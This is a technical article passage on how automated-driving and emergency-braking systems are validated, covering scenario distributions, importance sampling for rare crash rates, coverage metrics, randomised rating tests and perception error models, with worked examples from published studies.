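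Carmakers can also collect data from their customers' cars, a newer source that can record far more critical situations than any research project. *Estimating the Joint Probability of Scenario Parameters with Gaussian Mixture Copula Models* (Reichenbächer, Rank and colleagues, 2025) uses about 18 million events, supplied by Mercedes-Benz, in which a car ahead braked. A car sends a report when its assistance systems detect a critical situation and the customer has agreed to share data. If the camera and radar both miss a pedestrian, the systems detect no critical situation and the car sends nothing. Fleet data of this kind are therefore weakest on perception failures, which are the cases perception testers most need.

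### Why parameters have to be drawn together

Sampling each parameter separately from its own distribution will sometimes produce impossible scenarios, such as low sun at night or a car doing 60 km/h in a traffic jam. Failures in these scenarios are of no interest because the scenarios can't occur.

Drawing each parameter separately can also make dangerous combinations too rare in the tests. Suppose one pedestrian in ten steps out from behind a stopped vehicle, and one in ten runs. Separate draws would combine the two in 1% of scenarios. But if half of the people who step out from behind vehicles are running, the true share is 5%, and the tests would contain only a fifth as many of these cases as they should.

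In the VERDAS data, some parameters are linked and others may not be. Cars in the reconstructed German crashes averaged 44 km/h two seconds before hitting a pedestrian who came from the left, and 37 km/h when the pedestrian came from the right. Blocked views were about equally common from both sides, at 42% and 43%. An engineer could therefore draw the obstruction independently of the side with little harm, but could not do the same with the speed.

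Pedestrians and cars react to each other at a crossing. *Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Encountering Pedestrians at Unsignalized Crossings* (2017) therefore sets the approaching car's speed and position first, then draws a walking speed that depends on them.

A simple way to preserve such links is to pick a recorded event at random and change all its values slightly. *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric for Scenario-Based Assessment* (2022) in effect does this by drawing from a kernel density estimate. This method requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but every scenario it produces is a variation on a recorded event.

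Another method uses a copula, a function that describes how parameters depend on each other separately from how each is distributed. For two parameters x and y, the joint probability density is

f(x, y) = f₁(x) · f₂(y) · c(u, v)

Here f₁ and f₂ describe each parameter alone, and u and v are the ranks of x and y on a scale from 0 to 1. The last factor, c, is the ratio of how common a combination is to how common it would be if the parameters were independent. In the running-pedestrian example, the corresponding ratio is 5.

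The most common version, the Gaussian copula, allows only one overall trend, such as "the faster the car, the larger the gap". Real traffic often has several groups. At the Stockholm crossing, pedestrians who went first moved differently from those who waited, and a single trend would blur the two. Reichenbächer and colleagues tried a copula built from several overlapping groups. On the Mercedes-Benz data, it fitted better than the Gaussian copula in both scenarios they studied. Compared with an ordinary mixture of bell-shaped distributions, it fitted better in one scenario and about equally well in the other.

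A distribution fitted to recordings reproduces their biases, however good the fit. These biases matter most when engineers use the distribution to estimate a failure rate, because the estimate weights each scenario by its probability in the distribution.

### Thirteen cars and an insurer's weights

The reinsurer Swiss Re and Stanford University based a track test on real crash statistics. *Performance assessment of ADAS in a representative subset of critical traffic situations* (Di Lillo, Triscari and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for twelve production cars and one prototype, which a German proving ground tested over eight months, starting in 2023. The prototype, which relied only on lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses), performed best. The lidar maker Luminar funded the study, but the paper states that the company had no part in the design, analysis or writing.

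Swiss Re used language-processing software to sort the crashes in its own databases into scenarios, and selected scenarios by how often they occur and how much harm they cause. The researchers argue that Euro NCAP selects mainly by frequency and so neglects rare but severe crashes. Their list had 224 settings, many at higher speeds than Euro NCAP used at the time, including approaches to a stationary car at up to 125 km/h. It also included a child on a toy car, a stack of pallets and a loose tyre.

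For each scenario, the researchers estimated how much a car's automatic braking would reduce the chance of a collision, from 0 (no reduction) to 1 (complete prevention). They then averaged these scores, weighting each scenario by its share of real crashes. The weights can change which car ranks higher. In daylight, car 4 scored 0.81 for a pedestrian walking along the road and 0 for a child hidden by an obstacle, while car 8 scored 0.59 and 0.64. If the first scenario made up 80% of crashes and the second 20%, car 4 would average 0.65 and car 8 would average 0.60. With the shares reversed, car 4 would average 0.16 and car 8 would average 0.63.

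This happened in the actual results. The table uses the same track runs, with European and American weights, to rank some of the cars by how many collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users they should prevent.

| Car | Rank with European weights | Rank with American weights |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar prototype | 1 | 1 |
| Car 9 | 2 | 8 |
| Car 7B | 5 | 11 |
| Car 4 | 8 | 2 |

A single safety ranking for all countries may therefore be impossible, at least for cars with uneven abilities. Outsiders can't check the weights, because Swiss Re treats them as proprietary.

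With European weights, Di Lillo and colleagues estimate that the prototype would prevent 13% more collisions with other cars than the best production car, and 43% more collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users. With American weights, the figures are 16% and 25%. They expected two production cars to prevent no collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users. No production car reacted to the pallets or the tyre, which the researchers link to the absence of such objects from rating tests.

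The prototype's lead is hard to interpret because nobody measured false activations. The test did not penalize unnecessary braking, which a production car has to avoid because it annoys the owner. The researchers warn that the prototype may not yet have been tuned for ordinary driving. They ran each setting only once, and in about 43% of runs the driver steered away before an expected crash, so they had to calculate the impact speed.

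They also stopped raising the speed once a car failed to respond, and counted every faster run as a failure. If a car failed by day, they counted the matching night test as failed too. Seiniger warned that learned systems don't always get steadily worse as a test gets harder, and AAA's Tesla avoided the ordinary dummy slightly more often at night than by day. Skipping these runs saved a lot of track time, but some cars may have missed points they would have earned.

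The study also introduces a realism score, meant to check that the scenarios could happen on a real road. The method comes from *Realistic Extreme Behavior Generation for Improved AV Testing* (2024). It uses a neural network trained on a large amount of driving data to predict how road users move. The score measures how much the network's parameters would have to change for it to predict the movement in the test scenario. A tiny change means the movement resembles the training data. The scenarios averaged 0.0024, and a score above about 0.01 indicates that a scenario is unrealistic.

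The realism score replaces a vague judgement with a number that others can calculate, but its threshold comes from the team's own experiments, and people checked only a small sample of scenarios. The score also measures only movement, so a dummy on an empty track could get an excellent score while looking nothing like a person on a street.

### When is a catalogue complete?

A list of scenarios is useful evidence of safety only if it leaves out little that matters. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) proposes ways to measure this and tries them on drone recordings of more than 40,000 km of driving on German motorways. It sorts the driving into ten categories, such as a car cutting in or a car ahead slowing down.

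One measure is the share of recorded time that falls into at least one category. The ten categories covered about 75%. During the rest, either no other vehicles were nearby or their actions fit none of the categories. Adding the category "no vehicle ahead" would raise the figure to 100%, which shows how easily a vague category can improve the score. De Gelder and colleagues note that "driving on a motorway" would cover every moment on a motorway without giving a tester any useful information.

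Another measure checks for variety within the categories. The researchers attached 18 tags, such as "truck" or "vehicle changing lane to the left", which makes 180 pairs of tag and category. A pair with N examples scores N/n, up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number required. Coverage is the average score over all pairs. It was 100% with n = 10, but some pairs fell far short of n = 100, such as the one for a car merging into an occupied lane while another vehicle moved left, which had only 13 examples.

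Both measures compare the catalogue with a list or a set of recordings that somebody chose. The drone data contain only cars and trucks, so a catalogue could account for every second of them and include no pedestrians. De Gelder and colleagues distinguish coverage from completeness, which also requires the recordings to contain everything relevant, and they leave measuring completeness to future work. *scenario.center* (2024), which describes a scenario database, says that completeness can be argued for a particular use but not for a whole database.

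Statisticians can use the types that appear only once in the recordings to estimate how often new types will occur. If 5 of 10,000 recorded crossings belong to such types, the chance that the next crossing is of a new type is roughly 5 in 10,000. At that rate, a city with a million crossings a day would produce about 500 cases daily that are not in the catalogue. The estimate applies only to traffic like that in the recordings, and it depends on what counts as a type.

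### Motion is easier to describe than appearance

Most of these methods work best for movement. A few numbers, each with a natural scale, describe how a pedestrian crosses the road quite well. Someone walking at 5.5 km/h moves much like someone walking at 5 or 6 km/h, so an engineer can choose values in between and expect the result to be realistic.

Unlike speeds and distances, clothes, carried objects and backgrounds have no natural order from lowest to highest, so they can't be ranked for use in a copula. Test plans treat them as separate categories instead. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes tests for a pedestrian braking system that combine four walking speeds, seven angles and ten distances, which gives 280 scenarios for people crossing from each side. The pedestrians come in six versions, a man and a woman each in casual, business casual or business clothes.

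Tags are the usual substitute, but they hide differences that affect detection. If a catalogue used the tag "reflective clothing", a test with ADAC's safety vest alone would cover the tag but miss the workwear that almost all of the club's six cars failed to handle. A finer tag for strips on the legs would fix that case, but an engineer would know to add it only because ADAC had already found the problem. An engineer can choose the parameters for movement before testing, but often learns which details of appearance matter only after a car has failed.

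## Sampling scenarios to estimate a failure rate

Euro NCAP's grids give every cell equal weight, however often its scenario occurs on the road. Engineers can instead fit a distribution to recorded traffic, weight each scenario by how common it is, and estimate how often a car fails overall.

Let x stand for all the parameters of a concrete scenario, such as speed, direction and impact point, and let f(x) be the probability density of that combination in real traffic. Let I(x) equal 1 if the car fails in the scenario and 0 if it passes. The failure probability is

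p = ∫ I(x) f(x) dx

The integral adds up the probability of every scenario in which the car fails. Nobody can solve it on paper, because finding I(x) requires running the test.

### The cost of plain random sampling

The obvious way to estimate p, called Monte Carlo sampling, is to draw n scenarios at random from f, run them all and take the share of failures. This share has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). For the standard error to be no more than a fraction ε of p, the tester needs

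n = (1−p)/(pε²)

When failures are rare, estimating their rate with a relative error of 10% requires about 100 observed failures, so rarer failures require more runs. A system that fails in one scenario out of five needs 400 runs, while one that fails in one out of a million needs 100 million.

The figure depends heavily on which situations f describes. If f covers only emergencies in which the driver does nothing, automatic braking may fail in a fifth of them, and 400 simulated runs are enough. If f covers every encounter between a car and a pedestrian, failures are far rarer, because most pedestrians never enter the car's path.

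In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this to self-driving cars on public roads, with human drivers in the United States as the benchmark.

| What the test driving should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million miles) |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, if none occur during the test | 275 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
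| The rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 51 million miles |
| The rate is 20% below the human one (with an 80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion miles | 65 million miles |

The first row follows from the upper bound for clean runs if each mile counts as a run. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 mph (40 km/h) would need 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 400 years to drive the 8.8 billion.

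*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a reply on a system safety mailing list, questions why the fleet should have only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but Kalra and Paddock were asking about evidence before sale, and a fleet that large would consist mostly of cars already sold. Their software would also change many times in 14 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers also need other methods, including simulation, and that some uncertainty will remain even with them.

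### Testing the dangerous cases more often

Importance sampling reduces the number of tests needed by testing dangerous cases more often than they occur on the road, then weighting the results to correct for this. Suppose one pedestrian in 100 runs across the road, and a tester uses running pedestrians in 50 of 100 tests. Running pedestrians are then 50 times as common in the tests as on the road, so each failure involving one gets a weight of 1/50, or 0.02. If the car hits 10 of the 50 running pedestrians and none of the 50 walking ones, the estimated failure probability is 10 × 0.02 / 100, or 0.2%.

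The general rule takes one line of algebra. Let q(x) be a distribution in which dangerous scenarios are more common than in f. Multiplying and dividing by q changes nothing:

p = ∫ I(x) · [f(x)/q(x)] · q(x) dx

The right-hand side is the average of I(x)·f(x)/q(x) over scenarios drawn from q. The tester therefore draws n scenarios from q, gives each failure the weight w = f(x)/q(x), adds up the weights and divides by n. The only condition is that q must give some probability to every scenario that occurs in traffic and makes the car fail.

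A simple example shows how many runs this can save. Suppose the severity of an encounter, X, follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so that f(x) = e^(−x), and the car fails whenever X exceeds 14. The failure probability is then e^(−14), or about 8.3 × 10⁻⁷, and plain sampling needs about 120 million runs to estimate it with an error of 10%.

Now draw X from an exponential distribution with a mean of 14 instead. More than a third of the runs end in failure, and each failure has the weight 14·e^(−13x/14), which is about 0.00003 for a failure just above the threshold. The number of runs needed is

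n = (1/ε²) · (E/p² − 1)

where E is the average of the squared weights, with each pass counting as zero. In this example E/p² is 196e/27, or 19.7, so an error of 10% takes about 1,900 runs.

| Mean of the distribution that the tester draws from | Share of runs that fail | Runs needed for 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (real traffic) | 0.00008% | 120 million |
| 2 | 0.09% | 146,000 |
| 5 | 6% | 4,500 |
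| 14 | 37% | 1,900 |
| 50 | 76% | 3,200 |

Even a poor choice of q helps a lot here, but the best q is not the one that produces the most failures. When q has a mean of 50, three quarters of the runs fail, but most of those failures are at severities that almost never occur in traffic, so they add very little to the estimate.

### Finding a good distribution

In theory, the best q is f restricted to the scenarios in which the car fails. Every weight would then equal p, and a single run would give the exact answer. But the tester would need to know p to construct this q, so in practice engineers approximate it step by step.

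Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, sampled scenarios to estimate how often a car fails when another driver cuts in ahead of it. They used about 174,000 recorded lane changes from Ann Arbor, Michigan, in which the gap between the two cars was closing. They described each lane change by the speed of the car cutting in, the gap and the time to collision. They tested a simulated car with adaptive cruise control and an emergency brake modelled on that of a 2011 Volvo.

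They found q by the cross-entropy method. The computer simulates a batch of 500 lane changes, picks out the crashes and weights each by f/q. It then adjusts q to fit the weighted crashes as closely as q's formula allows, draws a new batch from the adjusted q and repeats. For crashes, q moved towards short times to collision, the quantity that triggers the emergency brake, and for conflicts, in which the car merely came too close, towards small gaps.

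Importance sampling reduced the number of simulated lane changes needed to estimate the conflict rate to within 20%, with 80% confidence, from about 5,900 to 364. The paper reports much larger speed-ups, about 2,800 for conflicts, 11,700 for crashes and 18,600 for injuries, because it compares miles instead of lane changes. A car in ordinary traffic covers 7.6 miles between such lane changes, and the simulation skips those miles. For conflicts, skipping them accounts for a factor of about 170, and importance sampling accounts for the remaining factor of 16.

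### Training the surrounding traffic

Three numbers are enough to describe a cut-in that lasts a few seconds. A longer drive among many vehicles involves thousands of choices, and each choice that the tester alters multiplies the weight by another factor. If the tester slightly alters 1,000 choices, so that each multiplies the weight by either 1.1 or 0.9, about one drive in six will by chance have a weight more than 20 times the typical one, and a few drives will largely determine the estimate.

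Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, avoided this problem by altering fewer than 2% of the manoeuvres near the car. Every second in their highway simulation, each of the other vehicles either changes lane to the left or right or takes one of 31 rates of acceleration. It normally chooses among these manoeuvres with the frequencies seen in recorded traffic. The software multiplies how often drivers make each manoeuvre by the estimated chance that it leads to a crash, then adds up the results for each vehicle. The vehicle with the highest total becomes the adversary for that second, and only its manoeuvre is drawn from a more dangerous distribution.

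The tester doesn't know how the car under test will react, so they estimate the chance of a crash using a simple driver model in its place. If the real car has different weaknesses, q may rarely select the manoeuvres that expose them. As a safeguard, the researchers drew the adversary's manoeuvre from the natural frequencies f in a fraction ε of draws. This keeps q at or above ε times f, so no single choice can have a weight above 1/ε, which is 2 at the recommended ε of 0.5. Their method needed about 500 times fewer runs than ordinary simulated traffic for one driving program and about 6,000 times fewer for another.

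Two years later, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to decide how often the adversary should make its dangerous move. Such training usually fails because almost nothing dangerous happens in ordinary driving. The researchers therefore removed the uneventful moments, more than 99% of the total, from the training data. On a two-lane highway, their method needed an average of 91,000 runs of 400 metres instead of 190 million.

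They also checked the estimate against 234 million runs in ordinary simulated traffic, and the crash rates agreed. But at 1.58 crashes per 10 million runs, the ordinary traffic produced only about 37 crashes, too few to reveal an error much smaller than 30%.

Finally, they drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. They estimated its crash rate to within 30% after about 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other. With ordinary traffic, they would have needed more than 20 million runs on each track.

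### Finding failures without a rate

Other methods search for failures without estimating their probability. In adaptive stress testing, a learning program controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as the movements of other road users or noise in the sensor readings. It receives a reward when the car crashes, and a larger one if the disturbances are plausible, so the search tends towards the most likely failures. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the first use of adaptive stress testing on a commercial self-driving truck system, together with a method that trains a generative model to produce failures. Both methods found failures where plain random sampling had found none. The researchers then looked for noise patterns common to the failures, to help engineers diagnose the cause.

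A list of failures can be a badly misleading measure of safety. Suppose car A has a single fault, which causes a crash in one encounter out of 1,000, while car B has 40 faults that each cause a crash in one encounter out of a billion. A thorough search would find one fault in A and 40 in B, although A crashes 25,000 times as often.

Some failures that a search finds will hardly ever happen in traffic. When Feng and colleagues trained vehicles only to make the car under test crash, three of them worked together to box it in. Zhao and colleagues object to worst-case testing for this reason and doubt that it is the fairest way to compare designs. Parashar and Fan produced 20 test scenarios from crash reports, one for each cluster of similar crashes. These scenarios can expose different kinds of fault with few tests, but the share that a car fails also doesn't estimate how often it fails on the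 road.

Developers still need such searches because an engineer can repair a fault without knowing how often it causes a crash. They can also use the failures to decide which scenarios to sample more often under q.

### A proposal for a probabilistic test

Henry Liu's group at the University of Michigan, which also produced the two traffic studies, wants estimated crash rates to become part of an independent test for self-driving cars. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue that assessment must shift from deterministic to probabilistic methods because cars now rely heavily on deep learning. They propose a two-part test.

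The Driver Licensing Test resembles Euro NCAP's grid. It has 14 scenarios, which represent 71.5% of crashes in the kind of urban driving its designers studied. For a vehicle cutting in, they calculated how hard the car would have to brake and compared this with human braking in 11,701 recorded cut-ins. They left out cases that need hardly any braking and cases that need more than any recorded driver managed, and spaced the remaining cases more closely where the risk was higher. The car drives each case three times and fails the whole test if it collides even once.

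In the Driving Intelligence Test, the car drives laps of a simulated town rather than working through a list of cases. The drivers of the other vehicles occasionally overlook something, as people do. Software makes the dangerous mistakes more frequent and weights the results to correct for this.

The group tried both parts on Autoware, a free driving program. Autoware passed 6 of the 14 scenarios. It avoided the pedestrian in all 50 cases at a marked crossing but collided in 26 of 33 cases elsewhere on the road. In one of these collisions, the pedestrian was 14.7 metres away at the start, and the researchers rated the risk as low. The car braked late and never harder than 2.5 m/s². About 3,500 laps gave an estimate of 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The laps also revealed a fault nobody had anticipated, in which the car could get stuck in a roundabout when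 another vehicle was in one particular position. Autoware's developers have since fixed it.

At one crash every 332 miles, plain simulated driving would have measured the crash rate to within 10% in about 33,000 miles. Importance sampling becomes essential when the car is nearly as safe as a human driver, and this trial didn't test it on such a car. The team tuned the simulated human drivers' mistakes to Michigan's records, so the nearly exact match between the simulated and recorded crash rates is weak evidence that the traffic is realistic in other ways.

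There is a larger gap in the demonstration. The team bypassed Autoware's perception and gave the program the true positions of other road users, even when it drove a real car on the track. Learned software was the reason for proposing a probabilistic test, and the crash rate leaves out the part that has to recognise a pedestrian. (A Tesla that used its own sensors passed all ten cases it drove in two scenarios of the licensing test, but at only 20 mph, and the team presents this as a demonstration of the method.)

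### The case for reasoned test cases

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, would rather have engineers work out the decisive cases by analysis. They complain that many test methods give results that are impossible to interpret. A collision is no evidence against the car under test if another vehicle cut in so closely that no car could have stopped. Driving through a green light without having to change speed doesn't count in the car's favour either, because a reckless driver would have done the same.

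Their remedy is to build each case around what the car can physically do. In the earlier example at 50 km/h, the car needed 13.5 metres to stop. A test with a pedestrian at 10 metres would be impossible and one at 40 metres would be easy. At 14 metres a good system can only just stop, so a collision is the system's fault. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* applies the idea to junctions. In its tests, one vehicle approaches the junction at the speed limit and another is stopped beyond it. It also criticises the Carla Leaderboard, a benchmark that scores driving programs statistically, because its results don't separate avoidable crashes from unavoidable ones.

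This objection is serious for searches, which can easily end in situations where a crash is unavoidable. It matters less for an estimated crash rate, because unavoidable crashes also happen on real roads, and the weights keep them as rare in the estimate as they are in the traffic model.

Reasoned test cases depend on two assumptions, which Li and colleagues call rationality and determinacy. Rationality means that a car which passes a hard case will also pass easier ones. Determinacy means that a car which completes a manoeuvre will also complete it from any point along the way. They tested eight open driving programs, and most did not satisfy these conditions. They conclude that strong guarantees are impossible at present and that developers should design for both properties. That may be good long-term advice, but their results favour sampling for existing programs, because even an erratic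 car has a failure probability that a random sample can estimate without either assumption.

### How the estimate can go wrong

The margin of error of a sampled failure rate covers only random sampling error. It is calculated as if f were correct, but f comes from a limited set of recordings. If the true mean severity in the earlier example were 1.1 instead of 1, the failure probability would be e^(−14/1.1), or 3.0 × 10⁻⁶, which is more than three and a half times the original figure. Running more simulations would not reveal this mistake.

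Engineers would need about 20,000 recorded encounters, ten times the number of simulated runs, to estimate the mean precisely enough for a 10% error in p. The most severe of these encounters would probably have a severity of about 10, so any estimate for severities of 14 and above would still depend on the assumption that the curve keeps its shape beyond the data.

Zhao and colleagues had to choose between an exponential curve and a Pareto curve, which fitted their recorded times to collision almost equally well. They took the exponential curve because it was simpler. A Pareto curve has a fatter tail, so it can produce more of the very short times that end in a crash. Their crash rate could therefore depend a good deal on which curve they chose, even though the recordings gave them little reason to prefer either.

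Missing a group of failures can distort the estimate even more. Suppose the car in the example also fails in one out of every 10,000 encounters with a severity below 2, perhaps because it doesn't recognise a certain coat. Most encounters are that mild, so the true failure probability is now about 8.7 × 10⁻⁵, a hundred times the earlier figure. But when the tester draws from the exponential distribution with a mean of 14, only about 250 of the 1,900 runs have a severity below 2. There is a 97% chance that none of these fails, in which case the tester reports a failure probability a hundred times too low, with a small margin of error. If one does fail, its large weight makes the estimate dozens of times too high. The method is still unbiased, but only in the sense that the average over many repetitions of the entire test would be right.

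*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), a paper on rare failures of language models, calls this problem under-coverage. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) shows it in an example with three separate failure regions. Methods that adapt q step by step can easily miss the third region, which biases the estimate. The paper proposes a q with heavier tails, so that more draws land far from the failures already found. Feng and colleagues found a similar problem in 2023. With one way of training the adversaries, crashes became more frequent during training, but the finished test underestimated the crash rate.

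Mixing in natural draws, as in the 2021 traffic study, keeps the weights small, but those draws find few rare failures. If half of the 1,900 runs came from f and none of these failed, they would only put an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure probability, which is thousands of times the estimate. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) gives margins of error for weighted estimates that hold for any finite number of runs. The usual margins assume that the estimate's errors follow a bell curve, which is unsafe when a few large weights dominate.

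Learned perception is especially prone to failures in mild encounters. Adversarial traffic methods measure danger by speeds and distances, so an encounter with a child in reflective clothes scores no higher than the same encounter with a child in a dark coat. In ADAC's tests, however, nearly every car failed with the reflective clothes. A q built from speeds and distances would draw scenarios with reflective clothes no more often than f does, if f includes clothing at all.

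Most of the studies avoid this by assuming perfect perception. The simulated brake that Zhao and colleagues used always had the exact gap and closing speed. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) is an exception. Its model of accident probability includes failure rates for perception and for driving decisions, and shows how much each contributes to the total. However, the model needs those rates as inputs. The paper suggests that carmakers could estimate some quantities in the model from fleet data, but allows that others may be too rare or too hard to observe.

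### Would random draws be fair?

A rating programme could draw its scenarios at random and keep them secret until the day of the test. Liu and colleagues expect randomised traffic to make a test harder to game. But manufacturers could reasonably complain that the results depend partly on luck. Suppose two cars both fail in 20% of scenarios, and each is tested on a separate random set of 30 scenarios. Their measured failure rates will differ by more than 10 percentage points about a quarter of the time.

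Giving both cars the same 30 scenarios removes much of this luck. Testers can reproduce the list by reusing its seed, the starting value from which a computer generates random numbers. A scenario that both cars pass, or both fail, has no effect on the comparison. If the two cars' results have a correlation of 0.8, the typical difference due to chance falls from about 10 percentage points to less than 5. With separate lists, testers would need five times as many runs to get the same reduction.

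A shared list is hard to keep secret, because testing takes months and makers' engineers may be present. The tester could publish the distribution f in advance, along with a cryptographic fingerprint of the seed, and reveal the seed after a group of cars has finished. Anyone could then check that the tester hadn't picked scenarios to help or harm a particular maker. The next group would get a new seed, so tuning a car to the old list wouldn't help, but luck would again affect comparisons between groups.

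Makers would certainly tune their cars to a published distribution, which is welcome except where f leaves something out, such as reflective workwear.

A maker could still challenge a result, because a laboratory can repeat a randomly drawn scenario as exactly as any cell in Euro NCAP's grid. The weights would be harder to defend, because in the example with 50 running and 50 walking pedestrians, a failure with a walking pedestrian counts 99 times as much as one with a running pedestrian. A single unlucky run could therefore sharply lower a car's score. A rating programme would probably do better to report the two groups separately.

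For a legal minimum, a regulator could set a limit on p. Showing that a car meets a 1% limit would take the 299 clean runs calculated earlier, far more than an official laboratory could drive for every model and scenario. American makers, who already certify their own cars, could do these runs in simulation, and the regulator could repeat a few on a track. This would work only if the simulated sensors and perception failed in the same situations as the real ones.

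## Simulating what the sensors see and get wrong

At 20 runs a day, a track crew would need three working weeks to drive the 299 failure-free runs required by a 1% limit on failures, for one model in one scenario. A computer can simulate them overnight, but most of the simulations described earlier assumed perfect perception, so they represented a road worker in reflective trousers and a pedestrian in jeans as identical moving boxes.

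Engineers can put learned perception back into simulated tests in two ways. They can replace the sensors and the detector with a perception error model, which is a statistical description of how a perception system's output differs from the truth. Or they can simulate the sensor signals, usually by rendering camera images, and run the real software on those signals.

### A statistical stand-in for the sensors

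Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, fitted an error model using nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 20-second drives in Boston and Singapore. People had marked the true positions of surrounding objects for every half-second of driving. The researchers replayed the recorded sensor data through the perception software of Apollo, an open driving program from the Chinese company Baidu, and saved the list of objects it detected. They then matched real objects with detected ones up to 10 metres away.

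Next they divided the area around the car into zones 30 degrees wide and 10 metres deep, and sorted the objects in each zone into four groups by how much of the object was visible. For each combination of zone and visibility, they estimated seven numbers. Two are the chance that a detected object stays detected from one moment to the next and the chance that a missed object becomes detected. The other five are the average errors in distance and direction, the spread of each error, and the correlation between the two. Where a zone had little data, the model moved its estimates closer to those of the neighbouring zones.

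During a simulated drive, the model looks up each pedestrian's zone and visibility and randomly determines whether the software detects the person. If it does, the model shifts the person's position by a random error. The driving software receives only the resulting list of detected pedestrians, so the computer doesn't have to draw an image. *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (2022) reports that a fitted replacement for a lidar detector missed objects much as the real detector did and used less computing power.

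The model could also include light as a condition, but each added condition leaves less data for each combination. Out to 100 metres, the zones and visibility groups make 480 combinations. Separating day from night would make 960, all fitted to the same 40,000 labelled moments. The model can't include a condition that nobody labelled, such as reflective clothing.

Piazzoni and colleagues fitted one model for a front camera, one for lidar and one for all the sensors together. They then had Apollo drive each of three scenarios 500 times with each model. The table gives the share of runs in which the car came within a metre of the obstacle, which they treat as a collision.

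| Scenario | Camera only | Lidar only | All sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps into the road | 99.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Slower car ahead | 61.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 59.0% | 0% | 0% |

The camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the other two. It failed because it misjudged the person's position so badly that Apollo didn't predict a collision, which a comparison of detection rates would not have revealed. (The result applies to Apollo's camera software, not to cameras in general.)

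### Misses that come in runs

An error model has to reproduce how long missed detections last as well as how often they occur. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a vehicle approaching a stopped car, where a crash takes 14 consecutive missed frames. The tracker drops the stopped car after the first nine, and five more lead to the crash.

If a detector misses 10% of frames and the misses are independent, the chance of it missing 14 given frames in a row is 0.1¹⁴, or one in 100 trillion. If a miss instead follows a miss 80% of the time, and the overall miss rate is still 10%, the chance is 0.1 × 0.8¹³, or about one in 180.

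Long gaps can also do harm after they end. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated motorway driving in which the car ahead sometimes vanished from the object list for more than 0.4 seconds. When it reappeared, the software treated it as a new object. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) compared several kinds of artificial error and found that missed objects and blind regions raised the odds of harm most. The harm also depended on how long the errors lasted.

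In the model by Piazzoni and colleagues, misses persist to some extent, because the chance of missing an object depends on whether the software missed it a moment earlier. But the labels are half a second apart, which is coarse for a brake that may have to act within a second. The chance of a miss also depends on nothing earlier than the previous step, so after a single successful detection, a simulated pedestrian in dark clothes becomes as easy to detect as anyone else, when a real one would stay hard to detect throughout the approach.

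### Sampling the rare errors

Dangerous runs of missed detections are rare, so a simulation with a good detector may never produce one. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, used importance sampling to address this. They fitted an error model to a camera detector's results on 37,498 labelled obstacles to predict the chance of detection from an obstacle's type, position, rotation and degree of occlusion.

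In their scenario, a car follows another at 70 km/h, starting 15 metres behind it. The car in front brakes abruptly, and the emergency brake comes on if the detector reports an obstacle within 10 metres. A run counts as a crash if the measured gap falls below 2 metres.

| Method | Runs | Crashes | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses at their fitted rate | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Half of all detections suppressed | 100 | 77 | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
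| Misses made more likely only where they matter | 100 | 52 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The second method produced the most crashes, but its estimate was useless. It added missed detections even at distances where they made no difference, so its crashes were extremely unlikely under the fitted model and their weights were close to zero. Over ten rounds of 100 runs, the third method learned to leave detection unchanged at safe distances and reduce it as the cars came close.

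No real car is as safe as the estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ suggests. The error model treats each frame's result as independent of the others, given the distance and other inputs. As the example with 14 frames showed, the probability would be enormously higher if errors persisted even moderately from one frame to the next. The model was also only fairly good at predicting which obstacles the detector would miss. Given one detected obstacle and one missed obstacle, it assigned the detected one the higher chance of detection 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that weather, time of day and reflections also affect detection but are not among the model's inputs. Their sampling method works well, but the accuracy of its estimate is limited by the accuracy of the error model.

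Both of these models start from the real road users and determine what happens to each, so neither can produce ghost detections, in which the sensor reports an object that isn't there. A carmaker that tuned its brake with such a model would see the benefit of braking earlier but not the false activations that ghost detections cause.

### Rendering the scene

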